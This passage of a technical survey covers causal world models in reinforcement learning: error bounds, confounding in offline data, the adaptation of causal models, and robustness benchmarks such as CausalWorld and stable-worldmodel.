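In the entangled version, the battery loses one unit of charge for each unit the block moves. Both versions predict the training data exactly.

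Under do(m = 2), a push of 4 moves the block by 2 and still uses 4 units of charge. To repair the factored model, we replace the position factor with the rule for the heavier block and leave the battery factor unchanged. In the entangled model, the same repair changes the predicted battery use from the correct 4 units to 2. If the model also derives the motor's temperature and wear from the block's movement, those predictions become wrong too.

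A lemma in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) shows that the error of a factored transition model is at most the sum of its factors' errors. Error here is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two probability distributions and ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose one push in ten starts to fail. The position factor now assigns 0.1 too much probability to "moved" and 0.1 too little to "stayed", so its error is 0.2. If the other factors are still exact, the whole model is off by at most 0.2. If ten factors are each off by 0.2, the bound is 2, which any model satisfies.

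Factoring confines the error to one component but doesn't correct it. If the model has no input for mass, its position factor stays wrong until new data arrive. The error can also spread over time, because the next prediction uses the wrong position as input.

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), restricting world models to the true causes of each variable significantly improved performance, even with a million episodes of training data. This agrees with the argument that a large dataset alone doesn't remove spurious inputs. However, the experimenters supplied the correct causes, so the result measures the benefit of knowing the causal structure but not the difficulty of learning it.

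### How model error turns into lost reward

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, connects a model's prediction errors to the value of policies. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_T be the largest L1 distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, and let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, for every policy and every starting state,

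|V_model − V_true| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the expected return. The squared term makes transition errors expensive over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the model puts just 1% of its probability in the wrong place at each step (ε_T = 0.02), the bound is already 99.

That figure is too pessimistic. The usual proof adds a new error at every step, as if the model could misplace more than all of its probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t of it remains. This gives the bound

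|V_model − V_true| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which is about 50 in the example. Nobody can improve on it in general, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches it. In the real MDP, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the model, it slips with probability ε_T/2 per step into a state with reward 0 and never gets out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from training models differently, since better analysis of the bound has nothing more to offer.

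An agent that finds the best policy for the model and then uses it in the real MDP loses at most twice this amount. The bound is doubled because the model can both undervalue the real MDP's best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks.

These formulas use the model's error in the MDP where the agent acts. The colour model has ε_T = 0 in the workshop's MDP. After someone paints a light block red, the model puts all its probability on the wrong next position, so ε_T = 2. With γ = 0.9, the tight bound is then 9 out of a maximum of 10. More generally, if a model is perfect in the old MDP, its error in the new one equals the difference between the two MDPs.

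*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out a practical weakness of the original lemma. The lemma uses the worst error over all states and actions, whereas training minimises the average error over the data. The survey gives a second version that uses this average, plus a penalty that grows as the evaluated policy departs from the behaviour policy. This version allows for a new policy but assumes that the transition function is the one that produced the data, so neither term would reflect a change such as repainting a block.

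A bound that does cover a new environment needs an assumption about what the environments share. One in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* has the form

error in the new environment ≤ δ + 2·L·W

Here δ is the model's largest error in training, and W measures how far apart the states visited in the two environments are in the model's representation. L limits how quickly the predicted and actual outcomes can change as the represented state changes. The bound requires a single law of motion, written in terms of the representation, to hold in both environments. If the representation includes mass, that law can be a/m. If it includes colour but not mass, the same push of 4 moves the same red block by 2 in one environment and by 4 in the other, so no value of L is large enough.

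All these results are upper limits, and a wrong model may not lower the return at all. In the block example, whether it does depends only on the goal. Suppose the goal is at 4 and the planner uses the colour model on the light block, now painted red. It pushes with 4, expecting the block to stop at 2, but the block lands on the goal. If the goal is at 2, the same false prediction leads the planner to push with 4 again, and the block overshoots, for a return of 0 where 1 was possible.

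Good performance is therefore weak evidence of a good model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents on three simple simulated tasks, which involved a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a jointed arm that reaches for a target. They gave each world model a sequence of actions and compared the internal states it predicted with those it inferred from what actually happened. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, two agents whose world models learn partly from reward, earned high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. When the models worked from images, their predictions for the cart and pole became inaccurate within 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the agents' policy and value networks may compensate for the poor models. They used random test actions to cover a wide range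 of states, so part of the error may come from situations that the agents rarely met in training.

A model can also predict rewards accurately while predicting the effects of interventions badly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a simulated running cheetah. The worse a model predicted how actions change task-relevant variables, the lower its return tended to be (rank correlation −0.90), yet the error in predicted reward was small and nearly the same for all five. The largest model had one of the best reward fits but the worst predictions of the actions' effects, and its return collapsed. Five models from one training recipe on one task can't establish a general rule.

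Vakalis also tested LeWorldModel, which learns from video without any reward. The cheetah's current speed could be read from the model's internal state, but the model's predictions of how different actions would change that speed over five steps were worse than predicting no effect.

### Do causal models adapt faster?

If a model is wrong after an intervention, the agent can collect new data and update it. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed that the model with the correct causal structure adapts fastest, because only one or a few of its mechanisms need to change. They suggested using adaptation speed to discover which structure is correct.

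*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) examined this idea for one cause and one effect. The causal model stores the distribution of the cause and the distribution of the effect given the cause. The anticausal model stores the distribution of the effect and the distribution of the cause given the effect. Both fit the original data perfectly. Each model then learns from new samples by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each sample. Standard convergence results suggest that the speed of adaptation depends mainly on the squared distance between the old parameters and those that best fit the new data.

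In a numerical example, a block's mass causes its colour. Half the blocks are heavy, and the workshop paints 10% of the blocks of each mass the wrong colour. In one scenario, the workshop starts making 90% of its blocks heavy. In the other, it starts painting 90% of all blocks red, regardless of mass. The distances use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as parameters.

| | Before | 90% heavy | 90% painted red |
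| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Causal model** | | | |
| Heavy | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Red, among heavy blocks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Red, among light blocks | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Squared distance to new parameters | | 4.8 | 19.3 |
| **Anticausal model** | | | |
| Red | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Heavy, among red blocks | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| Heavy, among blue blocks | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Squared distance to new parameters | | 12.0 | 14.5 |

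When the distribution of the cause changes, the causal model has to update one number, while the anticausal model has to update three and starts about 2.5 times as far from its new values. Le Priol and colleagues prove that if each variable has K possible values, the anticausal model's squared distance is at least K times the causal model's after any such change. This is because the change shifts the distribution of the cause given each of the K values of the effect.

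When the painting changes, the causal model again has only one number to update, but that number must change so much that the anticausal model starts closer. The number of mechanisms that change therefore doesn't determine which model has the advantage. Le Priol and colleagues show that when an intervention makes the effect independent of the cause, the causal model has the advantage only if the effect's new distribution lies within a certain distance of a point determined by the original distribution.

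The experiments used variables with 20 values and 100 randomly drawn cases for each way of generating the data. With one way of drawing the distributions, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model was still ahead on average over equal numbers of both. With another way, which produced distributions concentrated on a few values, the causal model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model was clearly ahead on average over both kinds of change. When the effect's distribution changed for only one value of the cause, the causal model had little or no advantage.

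Later work found other cases where the model with the correct causal direction doesn't adapt faster. In *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022), it adapted more slowly when the cause had a complicated distribution with 200 hidden components, because the one mechanism that had changed was hard to relearn. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute and finds that models with either direction adapt equally fast when only that attribute's distribution changes, since both represent it in the same way.

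Dividing a model into parts may matter more for adaptation than getting every causal arrow right. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that structured models adapted considerably faster than monolithic ones, but the causal model was only slightly faster than the other structured models. However, the causal model mostly updated the part that the intervention had changed.

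A world model in reinforcement learning predicts later states from earlier ones, so it rarely has to choose between a causal and an anticausal direction. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* points out that an agent can see that the rain comes before the umbrellas open, while a learner with only snapshots cannot. The world model still has to choose its inputs, and an input can precede the motion without causing it, as the colour model shows.

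## When do an agent's actions count as experiments?

A planner needs P(s' | s, do(a)), but a world model trained on records estimates P(s' | s, a). The two can differ even with unlimited records and a perfect fit, because whatever led someone to choose an action may also have affected its outcome. When the operator pushed heavy blocks harder, for example, a block's weight affected both the push and its outcome.

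### A reversal on two kinds of floor

A robot has to push a crate onto a mark. Half of the floors are slippery and half are sticky. A human operator can tell which is which, but the robot has no sensor for it and the records don't include it. The operator always uses the push more likely to succeed, which is gentle on slippery floors and hard on sticky ones.

| Push | Success on slippery floors | Success on sticky floors | Success in the operator's records | Success if imposed on every floor |
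| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Every gentle push in the records took place on a slippery floor and every hard push on a sticky one, so the recorded success rates are 0.9 for gentle pushes and 0.6 for hard ones. If the robot makes the same push everywhere, its success rate, averaged equally over the two floors, is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 for gentle pushes and (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 for hard ones. A robot that plans from the records therefore pushes gently and expects a success rate of 0.9, but gets 0.6, when pushing hard would have given it 0.7.

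Imitation doesn't solve the problem either. The operator succeeds 75% of the time by matching each push to the floor. A robot that copies the operator's mix of half gentle and half hard pushes succeeds only 65% of the time.

The floor is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Here are the two quantities written out, with each sum running over the two kinds of floor:

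- P(success | gentle) = Σ P(success | gentle, floor) · P(floor | gentle)
- P(success | do(gentle)) = Σ P(success | gentle, floor) · P(floor)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar pair for simulated objects whose mass or friction is hidden. Interventions in that paper change the state, for example by moving or removing an object, whereas the robot's interventions are its pushes.

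### When the two probabilities agree

Let H be everything the learner knows when it acts, A the action and Y the outcome. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, uses three standard conditions under which P(Y | H, A) equals P(Y | H, do(A)):

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of an action is the one that imposing the action would have produced. This fails if the operator's "hard push" was a two-handed shove and the robot's is not.
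- Conditional exchangeability: given H, the choice of action carries no information about what each action would have achieved.
- Positivity: at every H in question, every action in question had some chance of being taken.

Random choice guarantees exchangeability, because a coin flip does not depend on the floor. The alternative is to record everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues call this condition "no unmeasured confounder". They require that the recorded history include all observable causes of an action, and that any remaining randomness in the choice be independent of the noise in the rest of the system.

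Suppose the company installs a floor sensor. The records now satisfy exchangeability but not positivity, because the operator never pushes gently on a sticky floor or hard on a slippery one. The sensor becomes useful only if the operator sometimes departs from the rule. Let the operator make the other push by mistake 10% of the time. A thousand pushes then look like this:

| Floor and push | Pushes | Successes | Chance of this push on this floor | Successes divided by that chance |
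| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery, gentle | 450 | 405 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Sticky, gentle | 50 | 15 | 0.1 | 150 |
| Slippery, hard | 50 | 40 | 0.1 | 400 |
| Sticky, hard | 450 | 270 | 0.9 | 300 |

The last column adds up to 600 for gentle pushes and 700 for hard ones. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true effects, 0.6 and 0.7. This is inverse propensity weighting, which gives each rare choice more weight so that it represents the many similar cases in which the operator chose otherwise. Without the sensor, the same thousand pushes give success rates of 0.84 for gentle and 0.62 for hard, so gentle pushes still wrongly look better.

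The weights multiply over a sequence of actions. If a plan consists of ten pushes, each of which the operator makes only 10% of the time, a record of that sequence gets a weight of ten billion. Positivity can therefore hold in theory even when the dataset contains no example of the plan.

### The agent's own data and other people's

In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own data, and its actions usually count as experiments. Its policy chooses actions from its observations and random numbers, so a hidden property of the floor cannot influence the choice unless the observations reveal it. Exploration also makes the agent try actions it doesn't yet consider best.

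The world model must, however, receive everything the policy used, including its memory. Suppose a robot pushes a crate gently first and, if that fails, pushes it hard on the same floor. Gentle pushes fail on 10% of slippery floors and 70% of sticky ones, so seven out of eight hard pushes are on sticky floors. These hard pushes succeed 62.5% of the time, whereas a hard push imposed on a random floor succeeds 70% of the time. If the model's input includes the earlier failure, 62.5% is the correct prediction for a hard push at that point. If the robot stores only the crate's position and the latest push, its own data are confounded.

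Records of other people's actions are riskier to learn from, because those people often knew things they didn't write down. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments partly based on symptoms that aren't recorded. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) uses the example of a driver who brakes because of bad weather, which also makes accidents more likely. If the log omits the weather, braking can appear to cause accidents.

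The demonstrator can also be a machine with better sensors. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers. The offline agent saw all 11, while the online agent could not see the angle of the thigh joint. The online agent performed less than half as well as one with full information, and adding the offline data through commonly used algorithms didn't close the gap. Part of that gap comes from the missing sensor and would remain even if the data were unconfounded.

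### Two shops with the same records

In the earlier inventory example, stock that is not full becomes full the next day with probability 0.1 when the manager chooses not to reorder, but with probability 0.82 when a controller imposes the same decision. In Bareinboim and colleagues' equations, an operating error occurs on 90% of days and reverses both the manager's decision and the next day's stock. When the stock is not full, the manager therefore chooses not to reorder only on days without an error. After those days, the stock is full only if a swing in demand reverses it, which has probability 0.1. A controller imposes its decision whether or not an error occurs, so the stock becomes full when either the error or the demand swing occurs, but not both. This has probability 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82.

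The manager earns an expected profit of 0.1 a day, or 1 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. The best controller earns 0.82 a day, or 8.2 in total. It reorders only when the stock is already full, which is profitable because errors are so frequent. Nobody could find this rule from the records, because the expected profit in them is 0.1 for every combination of stock and decision, so all policies look equally good. Checking the Markov property wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both the recorded and the imposed transitions form valid MDPs.

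Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every MDP with this causal diagram has a twin with the same observational transitions and rewards but different interventional ones. Here is a twin for the shop. Errors affect only the manager's decision. The stock is full tomorrow if it is full today and the manager reorders, unless a swing in demand, with probability 0.1, reverses the result. The daily profit is 1 with probability 0.1 whatever anyone does. This shop produces the same transition and profit tables from the manager's records, but no controller can earn more than 1 in total. (The twin printed in the paper differs from the original's records in one of the four combinations of stock and decision.)

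Conversely, an agent that has run the shop itself knows the effects of its decisions, but it cannot deduce what the records would look like under a manager whose choices depend on the errors.

The causal hierarchy theorem generalises these results to Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, for almost all causal models, lower-level information alone is not enough to draw higher-level conclusions. Here "almost all" means that a model drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception.

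The theorem applies to data without causal assumptions. If we assume that the floor sensor records everything that influenced the operator's choice, the weighting calculation gives the right causal answer from observational records alone. The theorem also allows for correlations that reflect the true causal effect. Imagine a second warehouse where all floors are alike, gentle pushes succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 60%, and the operator chooses by flipping a coin. Its records match those from the slippery and sticky floors, but here gentle pushes do work better. An online agent can still learn the effects of actions it has tried, because its data are already interventional. It would need further assumptions to say whether a particular failed push would have succeeded if it had been harder.

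### When an expert never tries the alternatives

Confounding needs a hidden variable. A lack of coverage can ruin a world model even when the records include everything relevant. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain how data from a goal-directed expert can lead a model to ignore the action altogether. Let T(s' | s, a) be the true transition function and π(a | s) the expert's policy. Averaging over the expert's choices gives

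T^π(s' | s) = Σ T(s' | s, a) · π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all actions. This is the distribution of what happens next when the expert is in control. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the sum has only one term, so T^π(s' | s) equals T(s' | s, a) for every recorded transition. A model that has learned only T^π then fits the data exactly as well as the true dynamics, even though it makes no use of the action.

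In the earlier block task, with a mass of 1 and the goal at 4, the expert's push is always 4 − x. Every recorded push moves the block to 4, so the model "the next position is 4" has no training error. This model predicts that every push, even a push of 0, reaches the goal, so a planner has no basis for choosing between them. If someone moves the goal to 2, the model predicts that no push will reach it.

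Yu calculates the smallest error possible for a model that ignores the action when someone imposes the actions. It equals the mutual information between the imposed action and the outcome, which is how much the action reveals about what happens next. If the block starts at 0 and an experimenter flips a coin to choose a push of 2 or 4, the block stops at 2 or 4, so the smallest possible error is one bit per push. No amount of expert data reduces this error unless the model starts using the action.

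With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a learner would discover that the size of the push matters even if the expert rarely deviated. Suppose 1% of the pushes from x = 0 have a random size between 0 and 4. The model that ignores the action is wrong on those records, but its mean squared error over all pushes from x = 0 is only about 0.05, so a real network may gain little in training from using the action.

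Mixing data from several policies can also help. Nam and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether a mixture covers enough, especially when nobody knows which states the agent can reach. (Their benchmark measures how world models trained on one goal perform when the goal changes.)

### Observational and interventional learners

Yu proves that missing coverage and confounding can each make the effect of an action impossible to determine from demonstrations. In the coverage example, the demonstrator always takes action 0 and the outcome is always 0. Action 1 would lead to 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, but the demonstrations are identical because they never include action 1. In the confounding example, the demonstrator sees a hidden coin flip Z and sets the action A equal to Z. The outcome copies A in one environment and Z in the other, so the demonstrations are again identical,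 even though both actions are equally common. Setting A = 1 regardless of Z produces an outcome of 1 every time in the first environment but only half the time in the second.

A further theorem bounds the regret caused by this ignorance. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A learner that only observes must use the same policy in both, say action 1 with probability p. Its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/4. Imitating the demonstrator sets p = 0 and gives a worst-case regret of 1/2. After trying action 1 once, a learner knows which environment it is in and can then act with zero regret.

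The theorem assumes that the observer knows the reward and the exact demonstration distribution, as if from infinite data. This makes the lower bound stronger, because the observer's failure can't come from a small sample or poor training. The result for the experimenter assumes more favourable conditions, with only two possible environments, no noise in the outcomes, and a trial that doesn't count towards the regret. The theorem also establishes only that such a pair of environments exists, so the loss may be smaller in other cases. For the two warehouses with matching records, an observer does best by pushing gently with probability 0.75, which limits its regret to 0.075 in either warehouse.

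The same analysis applies to controllers that first predict a future and then infer the action that leads to it, like the video-based robot controller described earlier. Yu proves that if such a controller learns only from demonstrations, fits them exactly and samples futures in proportion to their probability, its policy is the same as that of direct imitation. The reason is that

Σ P(future | H) · P(action | H, future) = P(action | H)

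where the sum runs over all futures. Predicting the future may still make training easier or more efficient. The controller's components also contain enough information to calculate P(future | H, action) for any action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If the three conditions hold, a planner can use this to compare actions and do better than an imperfect demonstrator. Whether the system imitates or plans depends on how its designers use the predictions.

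### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning had already found that extra information can make a policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the driver's actions well, because braking usually lasts several moments. But when the imitator drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it sees a pedestrian and doesn't brake. If someone covers the dashboard during training, the imitator has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

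The experiments in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. Imitators with this extra input could predict the expert's actions well but, when they took control, still perform worse than imitators without it.

Unlike the mistake on the slippery and sticky floors, this one can happen even when the imitator sees everything relevant, including the pedestrian. The difficulty is closer to that of the painted blocks, because the light and the need to brake nearly always coincide in the demonstrations.

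To fix this, they trained a single policy network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then found the right subset by intervention. The imitator either asked the expert what to do in selected states or tried different subsets in the environment and compared the rewards. The first method requires an expert who is still available, and the second requires a reward signal, neither of which ordinary imitation needs.

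### Remedies and what they assume

**Proxy variables.** Sometimes the records omit the confounder but include a trace of it. Suppose a microphone picks up a squeak on 80% of sticky floors and 20% of slippery ones, and the operator again makes the wrong push 10% of the time. Of all gentle pushes, 18.6% succeed with a squeak and 65.4% succeed without one. Let x be the share of gentle pushes that succeed on slippery floors and y the share that succeed on sticky floors. Then

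- 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.186
- 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.654

The solution is x = 0.81 and y = 0.03. Squeaks accompany 26% of gentle pushes, so by the same reasoning, 90% of these pushes took place on slippery floors. Even though nobody recorded the floor type, the success rates must therefore be 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 on slippery floors and 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 on sticky ones.

This works only if the squeak depends on nothing but the floor, and if the two kinds of floor squeak at different rates. If both squeaked 50% of the time, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and no unique solution. The calculation also requires knowing the squeak rates. Methods from proximal causal inference typically use a second proxy instead, and need a more general version of the condition that the equations have a unique solution.

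Venkatesh and Malikopoulos apply this approach to model-based reinforcement learning with a hidden context, but use it to correct only the expected reward. Their transition model still averages over the context as it occurred under the expert's choices, so it estimates P(s' | s, a), which can differ from the effect of imposing the action.

Liao and colleagues correct both rewards and transitions by combining several datasets, none of which needs to be sufficient alone. Besides proxies, they use instrumental variables, which influence the action but have no other connection to the outcome. An example is a work schedule that randomly assigns the days on which the operator should push hard. They also use negative controls, which share the confounder but lack a causal link to the action or the outcome. Any correlation between a negative control and the variable it has no causal link to is a sign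 of confounding. The method relies on assumptions about the causal graph, about which mechanisms the datasets share with the target environment, and about how informative the extra variables are. The records aren't enough to fully verify these assumptions.

Even without a proxy, we can use the records to put limits, called Manski bounds, on each push's true success rate. When the operator makes no mistakes, 45% of all recorded attempts are successful gentle pushes, and 50% are hard pushes. A gentle push might have failed in all of the hard-push attempts or succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate is between 0.45 and 0.95. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for a hard push. If we also assume that the operator always chooses the better push, neither push can succeed more often than the operator does, so both upper limits fall to the operator's success rate of 0.75.

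A cautious agent can choose the action with the best lower bound. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a windy corridor next to lava to show why caution is needed. The expert can sense the wind and moves forward only when it is favourable. The recorded forward moves never end in the lava, but a learner that can't sense the wind would sometimes walk into it. Their method trains the agent on pessimistic predictions that are compatible with the records, and succeeded substantially more often than the standard method on confounded tasks. It assumes that the wind is independent from one step to the next, which rules out a hidden mass that stays the same for a whole episode. With continuous actions, any exact action has zero probability and the simple bounds are uninformative, so the method also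 assumes that similar actions have similar effects.

The cautious choice isn't guaranteed to be the best one. On the two floors, gentle pushes have a higher lower bound than hard pushes (0.45 against 0.3), but hard pushes are actually better.

Upper bounds may be more useful to an agent that can still explore, because they show where a high reward remains possible. Juliani and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the value of each state from the confounded records, and during online training they give the agent extra reward for moving to states with higher bounds. This extra reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, even if the bounds are loose, though loose bounds may slow learning. Their proof assumes that the maximum reward is known and that every action occurs in every state. For continuous control, they replace parts of the exact formula with approximations, such as averaging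 over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking a maximum, so the computed values may not be true upper bounds.

The most direct remedy is to impose the actions whose effects are in doubt. If the only two possibilities are the warehouses with matching records, 20 gentle pushes on randomly chosen floors are usually enough to tell them apart. The robot should expect 12 successes in the first warehouse and 18 in the second. If it picks the second whenever it sees 16 or more successes, it will be wrong about 5% of the time in either case. If the robot can't narrow the possibilities to these two and must learn from its own trials which push is better, it needs about 120 pushes of each kind to be right 95% of the time, because success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 are so close.

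An agent can experiment only if it is allowed to take actions that may fail, which is a serious obstacle in medicine or driving. An experiment also measures an action's effect only for the mix of floors where it is run. In a building where 80% of the floors are slippery, a gentle push succeeds 78% of the time and a hard one 76%, so a robot that had correctly learned to push hard in the first warehouse would make the worse choice here.

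## What happens when physical properties change?

When a robot does badly with a heavier block, the fault may lie in its world model, its policy, its planner or the way it encodes camera images, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Even if the world model is at fault, it may have the right causal structure and only lack data on heavy blocks.

### Separating the possible faults

Suppose a world model learned from blocks with masses between 1 and 2. The robot now gets a block with m = 4, which a push of 4 moves by 1, and it misses the goal. A different control would reveal each possible fault:

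| Possible fault | Control |
| --- | --- |
| The model has no information about the mass | Supply the true mass and train the model again |
| The model uses the colour, which went with mass in training | Repaint a block of familiar mass and see whether the prediction changes |
| The model uses the mass, but its formula is wrong above 2 | Leave masses near 1.5 out of training, then compare the errors at 1.5 and at 4 |
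| The image encoder turns an unfamiliar picture into misleading features | Keep the physics fixed and change only the picture |
| The prediction is right, but the planner or policy chooses badly | Plan with the true simulator in place of the model |

Predicting the block's motion from its colour is a causal failure, because colour doesn't affect how the block moves. A model that uses the right input can still fail to extrapolate, with a formula that is right up to 2 but wrong at 4 because the model has no data on such values.

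*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) treats the second problem formally. It calls interventions "support-extending" if they produce input values that never occur in training. The learner then needs a further assumption about how the law extrapolates, as with the four formulas that all fit at m = 1. For example, if the law must have the form k·a/m with one unknown constant k, one push of one block is enough to determine the law for every mass. With such an assumption, a model can transfer even to test data arbitrarily far from the training data.

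### CausalWorld

The benchmark *CausalWorld* (2021) was an early systematic test of policies under controlled physical changes. Its three-fingered robot moves blocks into a goal shape, and the score is the fraction of overlap between the blocks and that shape. The experimenter can set gravity, friction, the mass and colour of the robot's links, the goal, and each block's mass, size, colour and position. For each variable, Ahmed and colleagues define a set A for training and a set B for testing, which meet only at their boundary. Here are four of them, in the simulator's units:

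| Variable | Set A | Set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Block size, per side | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Gravity | −10 to −7 | −7 to −4 |

An experimenter can draw one variable from B and the rest from A, which isolates the effect of that variable.

The agents trained under one of three curricula:

- Curriculum 0 repeats the same default task in every episode.
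- Curriculum 1 draws a new goal position and orientation from A each time.
- Curriculum 2 draws all the variables from A at once.

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents on four tasks: pushing a block, lifting it, carrying it over a barrier, and stacking two blocks. With three learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and five random seeds for each combination, this made 180 agents. They then tested the agents under 12 protocols, with 200 episodes per protocol. One protocol is the default task, and the others vary one or more variables within A or B.

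On the pushing task, agents from curriculum 0 did well on the default task and when the block started in new positions from A. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since the agents had pushed the block all over the arena during training. The same agents did badly with new goals. Agents from curriculum 1 handled new goals robustly and otherwise performed much like those from curriculum 0. Agents from curriculum 2 learned no useful skill, even though PPO trained for up to 100 million steps.

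The goal never moved under curriculum 0, so nothing in training penalised a fixed rule like "push with 4 − x". The weakness on new goals therefore doesn't require a causal explanation.

Ahmed and colleagues raise two possible explanations for the failure under curriculum 2. The agents may have needed more training, or no single strategy may work for every combination of settings. The agents could not observe the randomised parameters, so they could not simply choose a different push for a heavier block. Training another set of agents with the true parameter values as inputs would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

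This failure also limits what the benchmark can show about mass and friction. Comparing A with B cleanly tests familiar against unfamiliar physics only for agents trained on all of A, and those agents learned nothing. For agents that had only pushed one block, almost every mass in A was new too. The protocols also never vary friction on its own. Ahmed and colleagues draw conclusions about positions and goals from the pushing results, but none about mass or friction.

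These results don't test world models, because PPO, SAC and TD3 are model-free, meaning they learn a policy without learning to predict the next state. To test world models in *CausalWorld*, one would fit a model to the agents' recorded pushes, measure its prediction error under each protocol, and compare a planner that uses the model with one that uses the simulator.

### Changed shapes and sizes in stable-worldmodel

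*stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives world-model researchers similar controls. The software contains 16 environments, each with 6 to 17 adjustable "factors of variation". With a simulated cheetah, for instance, the experimenter can change the torso's density or the floor's friction, or lock a joint in the back foot.

The robustness results come from Push-T, a task where a small agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching target. Its 16 factors cover colour, size, shape, angle, position and velocity, but not mass or friction, so the results are about geometry and appearance.

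DINO-WM, the first model tested, passes each camera image through DINOv2, a large pretrained network that stays fixed, and learns to predict how the resulting features change. A planner then searches for actions that lead to the features of a goal image. DINO-WM reached 94% of goals when the start and goal came from expert demonstrations, but only 12% when they came from a random policy's trajectories. When one factor changed, its success rate was between 4% and 20%.

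The fair baseline for the 4% success rate with a changed factor is 20%, not 94%. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), a later and larger study, reports the same figures for DINO-WM and makes clear that the tests with changed factors used random-policy trajectories. It reports a 20% success rate on such trajectories when nothing was changed. The study also tested LeWorldModel (LeWM) and PLDM, which learn their image encoders and predictors together.

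| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Target size | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Agent angle | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Target angle | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| Target position | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent velocity | 16% | 16% | 14% |
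| Agent colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Target colour | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |

Most of these rates appear to come from 50 trials each. If so, a rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, and for DINO-WM only the two 4% results clearly differ from the baseline. LeWM and PLDM had higher baselines, and most changes cut their success by more than half.

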